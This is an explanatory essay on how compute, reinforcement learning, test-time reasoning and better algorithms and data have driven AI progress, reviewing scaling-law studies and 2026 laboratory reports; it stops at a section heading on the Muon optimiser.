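GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was an early demonstration of how much models can improve with more computing power. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern recalls being surprised not to see the diminishing returns that many people had expected from making a network so large. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper describing GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested versions of different sizes on arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit additions about half the time and three-digit ones less than a tenth of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter version solved all the two-digit additions and 80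 per cent of the three-digit ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. When the three counted the wrong digits instead, the same GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. But the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to a user who needs the right sum.

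The abilities that a lower loss will bring are harder to predict. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, that error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge as error falls. They think experiments could refute only the weak version, because the strong one does not predict exactly which abilities will appear or when. Developers can sometimes predict results on particular tests. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting its score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that only 39 per cent of the cases they examined followed such a predictable trend.

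OpenAI still tracks the older measure, loss. In December 2026, according to Zvi in *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to follow progress. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. This means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

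### Spending compute on practice

Chinchilla's formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning, which doesn't need new human text but does need tasks with answers that a program can check.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied this stage to a pretrained model by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding it mainly for correct answers. The model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had told it to reason for longer.

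Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a scaling law for this stage in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost one or two million dollars at a few dollars an hour. Instead of a power law they fitted an S-shaped curve, since a success rate cannot go above 100 per cent:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

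*R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling that the method approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *k* sets how steeply it improves. If *k* is 2, the model has made 80 per cent of the possible gain at twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 94 per cent at four times *C*<sub>mid</sub>. Using more compute on the same method after that can add only the remaining 6 per cent.

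A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters predicted the second half well. Many of the techniques that researchers debate changed only how fast a model approaches its performance ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself. Doing the arithmetic in the network's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, a gain that the less precise version could not have matched with any amount of compute. A method that does better than another in a small test can still have the lower ceiling, so developers need fairly long runs to tell which is better.

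In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord drew a gloomier conclusion from two graphs OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. One plotted accuracy on AIME against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in either, but about half as fast for reinforcement learning. By Ord's reading, an improvement that took 100 times as much compute for answering would take about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

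Ord thought companies had been able to afford to scale up reinforcement learning because they started by spending almost nothing on it. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training budget by 9 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent of that budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. A second million-fold increase would multiply that cost by about a million, which is more than any company could afford.

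A plausible reason for the inefficiency is that reinforcement learning provides much less information per token than pretraining. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then be graded only as right or wrong, which gives it at most one bit of information about all of them.

Ord's arithmetic is sound, and it implies that the easy gains from this source would run out once reinforcement learning became a large part of the budget. But the forecast assumes that methods stay the same, and Khatri's results show that a change of method can raise the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, but a one-off boost would produce the same pattern for a while. Todd's *Are the last 3 months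 the start of an AI acceleration?* raised a similar worry that one striking result on long tasks might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that nobody could sustain.

### Spending compute on each answer

Developers can also let a trained model work longer without changing it. The simplest way is to have it write out more reasoning before it answers. Another is to run it many times and take the most common answer, or have a second program choose the best.

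In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, solved 12 per cent of the AIME mathematics problems. Its newer model, o1, solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each problem, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. Raising the score from 74 to 93 per cent therefore took about a thousand times as much computation.

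Its successor, o3, showed similar returns on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in December 2024 that o3 solved 75.7 per cent of the puzzles in one configuration and 87.5 per cent in another that used 172 times as much compute, roughly halving the failures.

Extra compute can be used to train a larger model or to let a smaller one do more computation on each problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these two uses on mathematics problems, keeping total compute equal. On problems it could already sometimes solve, a small model with extra compute did better than a model about 14 times larger that answered directly. On the hardest problems, extra compute per problem helped very little, and the compute was better used for pretraining.

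Longer thinking also raises the cost of every request. Making 1,000 attempts may be worth it for a new mathematical proof, but would be far too expensive for a chatbot that helps people write emails.

How much a model thinks is also a poor guide to how good it is compared with other models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its intelligence index, but Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. At Google's launch discount, a task cost $1.99 on Argon and $3.26 on Astra, but at the standard price it will cost $3.98 on Argon.

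### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) attributes Argon's above-trend performance to more investment and more compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, 2026). DeepMind did not find that AI was significantly speeding up AI research. It tracks how good its models are with an index that combines 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

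This supports the view that more compute still improves capability at the frontier, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because DeepMind did not train a second Argon with the old amount of compute for comparison. Its wider assessment of AI's effect on research relied on a survey of 12 senior staff. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports a different explanation from the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. On November 30 he attributed the faster pace to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. He may have had later models in mind, since Google had released several after Argon.

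Google's spending at least shows that its managers believe more computing power is valuable for frontier research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company's cloud business was giving up revenue so that frontier research could have the chips (Kantrowitz, *Sundar Pichai*).

Evidence from Anthropic, however, seems to show that progress can speed up for reasons other than growth in training compute. In November AP reported on a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which had spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It believed that much of the increase came from AI's help, and it "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range around the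 estimate is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade.

The two reports are compatible, because METR was explaining a change in the rate of progress. Under a power law, compute that grows by the same factor every year reduces the error by the same factor every year. Compute can therefore be responsible for most of this steady progress without explaining why progress later doubled in speed. METR's finding also concerns the compute that trains models, but the AI systems that help Anthropic's researchers need compute too. If METR is right, some of the compute that now matters most for progress is used for inference inside the laboratory, which scaling laws for training don't take into account.

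### Is scaling dying?

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, thinks the industry has put far too much faith in compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better, because governments were starting to regulate models by the FLOP used to train them. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

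Hooker's best-known evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models. She adds that large networks contain many redundant parameters, that better data and better training after pretraining can make up for a model's smaller size, and that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not what a model can do.

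A small model that outperforms a larger one hasn't necessarily used less compute, because it may have been trained on much more data. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Its training took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly twice the roughly 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> used for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters but was trained on 366 billion tokens. Meta was willing to train Llama-3 8B for so long partly because a small model is cheap to serve afterwards.

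Falcon is a better example for Hooker. It took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times as much as Llama-3 8B, and the refitted Chinchilla formula would give it a clearly lower loss. It lost anyway, seven months after its release, to a model with better data and methods. Compute is evidently a poor guide when one compares models from different makers and years. (How much of past progress came from better algorithms is a large question of its own.)

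A fairer test holds the methods fixed. In 2024 Meta trained the three base models of its Llama 3.1 family on similar data, about 15 trillion tokens each, and varied the size. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored about 67, 79 and 85 per cent on MMLU. Using fifty times the compute cut the share of wrong answers from 33 to 15 per cent. The last sixfold increase in compute still improved the score, but by only six points, a diminishing return that is expected under a power law.

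The results from 2026 look similar, as far as outsiders can tell. Google does not publish the size of its models, but it sells a cheaper, lighter range called Flash alongside its largest ones. In September, Google's Argon scored 12 points more than the latest Flash model on Artificial Analysis' index, and 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best large model seven months earlier. Google would have had little reason to build Argon if size had stopped mattering.

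Hooker's argument is stronger when applied to the compute used in the final training run, the number that regulators use. GPT-5, for instance, was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller final run. A FLOP count for that run also leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments and long answers. That makes this measure less useful, but it hardly shows that a company could do without the compute. Anthropic's total compute grew almost fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, roughly the same period in which METR found the company's progress speeding up.

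## How much of past progress came from better algorithms?

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by tracking how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance over time. The 44-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown found in image recognition, for instance, means the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gathered evaluations of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. The 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold saving a year.

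### Adding the date to a scaling law

A direct comparison needs an old model and a new one with the same score on the same text, and few such pairs exist. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a formula to all the models at once. They took the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and let both error terms shrink over time:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

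*Y* is the date of the model, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year, and *a* and *b* set how fast methods improve. In the last term, *t* years of progress reduce the error as much as multiplying the training data by *e*<sup>*bt*/β</sup> would. Effective data therefore doubles every *T<sub>D</sub>* = (β/*b*) ln 2 years, and effective parameters double every *T<sub>N</sub>* = (α/*a*) ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two growth rates add up:

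$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. In the actual fit, nearly all the gain appeared in the data term, so newer models got more out of each token of training text but hardly more out of each parameter.

The interval is wide partly because the data are poor. Ho and colleagues found over 400 models, but they had the date, size, amount of training data and a comparable score for only 231, few of them from before 2017. Models also grew larger in the same years as methods improved, so a formula that attributes more of the progress to size and less to the date can fit the data about as well as one that does the opposite. The team tried around 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 3.3 to 11.3 months, and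 the published interval is wider because it pools estimates from different versions.

In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho has since pointed out that the formula also assumes every developer's methods are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

### Sharing out the credit

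From 2014 to 2023, the estimated trend in better algorithms compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in compute. The physical compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms, which attributes 58 per cent of the growth to physical compute and 42 per cent to algorithms.

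Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It averages how much each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be introduced. By this method, compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

They estimated the transformer's contribution separately. At the scale of recent frontier models, earlier designs would need 9.6 times as much compute to match its performance, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

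However, the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues observed no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that some new methods might bring little benefit to models much smaller than today's.

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

If methods had really become 22,000 times as efficient, researchers should be able to list the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, replacing a single part of a modern model with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

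On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the savings were small:

| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Better placing of the step that keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 times |
| Better rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW rather than plain gradient descent) | 1.67 times |
| Better way of telling the network the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| Better function inside each layer (SwiGLU rather than GeLU) | 1.17 times |
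| Better schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05 times |

Multiplying even these figures together overstates the total saving. The team compared its modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was the leading design before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. Multiplying the separate savings gave a prediction that the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute, but the measured saving was only 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

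Some improvements were too hard to test on such small models, so the team took estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of a large network for each token, reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 2. Better datasets reduce it by a factor of about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to just under 10. Multiplying by the measured gain of 7.9 brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

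### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each design, the reducible error fell as a power of compute, but the transformer's error fell faster. Its exponent was 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a given transformer:

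$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto \left(C_{\text{transformer}}\right)^{0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx \left(C_{\text{transformer}}\right)^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the saving rose from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. An early transformer had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so the later improvements together give a small saving that hardly changes with scale.

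The other change that matters more at larger scale is the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's. The team used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the compute saved, instead of running an experiment. Kaplan's advice wastes little compute at the model sizes his team tested, but more and more as models grow.

For a budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated savings are as follows:

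| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, trained on Kaplan's advice | 352 times |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88 per cent of the total. Better data or many small improvements could account for the remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the decade might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Hardware improved by a factor of about 32 over ten years, by the usual rule of a doubling every two years.

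The exact total is unreliable. The experiments took three days on eight old GPUs, and the results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the results at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP the same, can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the study gave more than 20,000 for a budget of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better if people had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have spent on transformers.

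The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported, because the team measured that growth directly. The two changes also accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test.

### A method worth 2 times or 50 times

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small training run and by a factor of 50 in a run 10,000 times larger. A company trains a small model with the old method, then four years later trains a model with the new method and 10,000 times the compute. To match the second model with the old method, the company would have needed 500,000 times the compute of its first run (10,000 × 50).

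How much of this 500,000-fold gain came from the algorithm depends on the order in which one counts:

| Order | Gain from the method | Gain from compute | Method's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first, then more compute | 2 times | 250,000 times | 5 per cent |
| More compute first, then the method | 50 times | 10,000 times | 30 per cent |

Both orders are valid. A Shapley calculation would average the two shares and credit the method with about 18 per cent of the gain, but this is only a convention for dividing a gain that needed both.

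The example also shows that measured progress can continue when nobody invents anything new. If the company had adopted the method at the start and then increased its compute tenfold each year, the method's advantage over the old one would have grown from 2 to 50 times in four years. An economist who tracked efficiency against the old method would report algorithmic progress of 2.2 times a year. A university group that used the same method but never got a larger budget would have gained only the initial factor of 2.

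Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with real designs, using a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

A large part of the measured gain from better algorithms went to developers who were also buying far more chips. The 22,000 figure is therefore much weaker evidence that better algorithms can replace large investment in chips.

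### Which ideas help everyone?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which separates advances by whether they need large compute, also found the biggest gains among those that do. Based on the papers that introduced each method, it estimates that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture of experts by a factor of 7 to 11. Two advances that should help at any scale, a better way of encoding word order and an early normalisation method, each reduce it by a factor of about 1.7.

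The estimate of an 11-fold gain from mixture of experts is probably too high. It comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 31 million and performed about as well or worse. The study acknowledges that the two companies differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of at most 2-fold relies on more closely matched comparisons.

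The study's own experiments used models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods were meant to reduce the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. In the smaller model, they needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the plain version. In the larger model, they needed only slightly more than the plain version. This fits the idea of a scale-dependent improvement, although neither method helped at either size.

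The combined saving from the supposedly universal improvements was 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger one. The team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, far short of full training, which may explain part of the decline. Still, the result is a reason to expect a saving of less than 3.5 times from these improvements in a model of useful size.

### Estimates for newer models

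Old tests of text prediction say little about models that can solve research-level mathematics, while most newer benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability *C<sub>m</sub>* and the benchmark's difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>*:

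$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α<sub>b</sub> sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. Two models scored on different benchmarks can be compared if other models have scores on both benchmarks.

The team then related capability to training compute *F*:

$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

*k* measures how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same. The estimate of *k* comes from Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes trained with the same recipe. Any capability that compute does not account for is attributed to *b*, the quality of the methods. With an average *k* of 0.168, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

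The estimate depends heavily on *k*. Using the Llama 2 family gives a saving of 4 times a year. Using the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20 times, because those models improved less with size, so more of the progress is attributed to better methods. The full range is 1 to 50 times. The calculation also assumes that *k* is the same for old and new methods, which rules out the kind of scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found.

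### Do leading developers have a secret sauce?

Developers might also differ because some know things that others don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and explained it by the training compute, the period of release, the developer, and a remainder specific to the model.

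The study found that some companies have methods of their own that use compute more efficiently. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for release date, a model near the top of its developer's range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, so even a company with good methods doesn't apply them equally well every time.

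Shared progress, which reached all developers, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025). Oddly, the estimate was already that high for the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress in the last year or so of the data. The study leaves out reasoning models, which may account for much of the progress by then.

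Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to their training compute. After correction for lucky guesses, scores rose from 30 per cent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 85 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. This is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the unit of the regression. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for such a large OpenAI model.

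That large negative remainder suggests an error in the input. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, based on a website's guess. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the cluster, 100,000 H100s for 165 days, would allow only 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed throughout. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges, at 35 per cent utilisation, gives about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Using that figure in the same regression, compute contributes about 2.0 of the 2.5, which is most of the improvement but no longer more than all of it. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the website's guesses, and scale remained the main factor at the frontier.

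Below the frontier, better methods made a much larger difference. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold. However, Nvidia made the model that set the new low, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and distilling it. The 50-fold figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.

### From yearly savings to a share of progress

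The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year. With this figure, each estimate of yearly savings implies a share of the growth in effective compute:

| Source | Compute saved per year | Range | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 | 32 per cent |
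| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 | 39 per cent |
| Mertens and colleagues (shared progress) | About 3.5 times | Not given | 44 per cent |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 53 per cent |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 59 per cent |

The first range covers only the test in which Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponents. Between a third and three-fifths is a reasonable central answer, but the ranges together run from zero to about 70 per cent. Epoch AI's figure is Ho's personal judgement, and it is higher partly because it includes the later stages of training.

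Similar numbers from different studies also support one another less than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on a discussion forum, discusses three well-known estimates that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. Two are for the compute needed to train a model, while the third is for the cost of running one, which can fall for quite different reasons.

### Better data counts as a better algorithm

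In all these studies, "algorithmic progress" is whatever remains after accounting for compute. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it comes from better data. Developers used to train on largely unprocessed web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. Beren thinks changes to the networks themselves have recently begun to matter more, with new designs at DeepSeek and Google and a new rule for adjusting parameters called Muon.

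*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the argument, at least for small models. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both together reduced it 15-fold over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year. This is much less than the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined improvements.

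Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any useful text and may do worse if filtering leaves too little to train on. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. Networks that are stable at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP can break down at a million times that scale, and a method that prevents this would save no compute in a small test.

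Better data also costs money. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Some of the savings in training compute also depend on compute used to train or run other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute, but training it required BERT. Artificial text also takes compute to produce, because a model has to write it.

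### Reasoning and tools

Most of these studies cover little of what happens after pretraining, the source of much of the progress since 2024. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately excluded it, and Mertens and colleagues dropped ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer. When they included the ten models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models is worth about a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. Outsiders cannot yet measure a trend because developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining.

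Tools are even harder to account for in this way. A model that can write and run a short program can do long multiplication correctly even if it didn't learn to multiply in training, and a model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorised the answer. Neither gain requires extra training compute. Many of the scores used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* come from outside testers who gave different models different supporting software, so some of the sixfold yearly saving may come from that software rather than from better training.

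## Can new ideas be found without large computers?

Companies spend far more of their research compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that finding better methods takes a lot of compute. Yet the transformer came from experiments on a few dozen GPUs at most. If good ideas usually take that little compute, a group with few chips could contribute a lot to progress, even if somebody else has to pay for the large model that uses its work.

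### Pricing thirty-six innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett chose methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024 whose parameters anyone can download. For each method, Barnett added up the FLOP for all the models in the paper that introduced it.

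Most of these experiments would be cheap to repeat. The last column prices the arithmetic on H100s at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour:

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $64 |
| Rotary embedding (encodes word order) | 2021 | 9.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $150 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data to and from memory) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | $1,000 |
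| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $170,000 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $190,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $620,000 |

The transformer's inventors used a machine with eight GPUs, which together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of one H100.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 could have appeared under a legal limit on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which would cost about $3,000 at the prices above. Capping hardware at the speed of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half.

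Both results depend heavily on older ideas. All eight entries on the list from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and their median of about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is some sixty times GPT-2's total. The hardware result is weaker still, because Barnett had hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations. Of the 13 without hardware figures, ten took more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Eight H100s would need six weeks for 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and more than a year for 10<sup>23</sup>.

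Nine of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic. Most of these reach the same mathematical result more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model. But some innovations needed a lot of hardware. One method for dividing a training run among many chips was tested by its inventors in 2021 on a cluster as fast as about 480 H100s. A group with eight chips could have had the idea but could hardly have shown that it worked.

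Among the other 27, the compute used to develop each new idea grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Chips gave about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, so spending on a typical idea nearly doubled annually. If compute kept growing at that rate until 2028, the median would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would cost $1.6 million at today's prices. The largest training runs have grown faster, at about 5-fold a year, so these experiments have become smaller relative to the models they improve.

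It is also unclear how much of this compute the ideas needed. Most of the 2024 entries came from Meta and DeepSeek, which had plenty of chips. Barnett expects researchers with fewer chips would run smaller tests and give up on weak ideas sooner.

### Failures, scale and hindsight

However, Barnett's method misses a lot of spending because it counts only the experiments reported in the published paper. Nobody knows how many failures came before each success. If there were a hundred, each as large as the successful attempt, a median idea from 2024 would cost $20 million instead of $200,000. Few university groups could pay that, but a company with an $8 billion research budget could fund several hundred such ideas a year.

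The paper that introduces an idea may not include the larger tests needed to show whether it still works in a big model. Some improvements have a greater effect in larger models, so a small test can underestimate them, while others fade as models grow. Other people often pay for the larger tests later.

Hindsight is the hardest of these problems to correct for. Barnett started from successful models and worked back to the ideas in them, but a researcher in 2017 faced many promising designs and did not know which would succeed. Someone who already knew which experiments to run could repeat the transformer experiments for $64 of today's chip time. A company looking for new ideas has to pay to test all the ones that look equally good beforehand.

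### Muon, from eight chips to a trillion parameters

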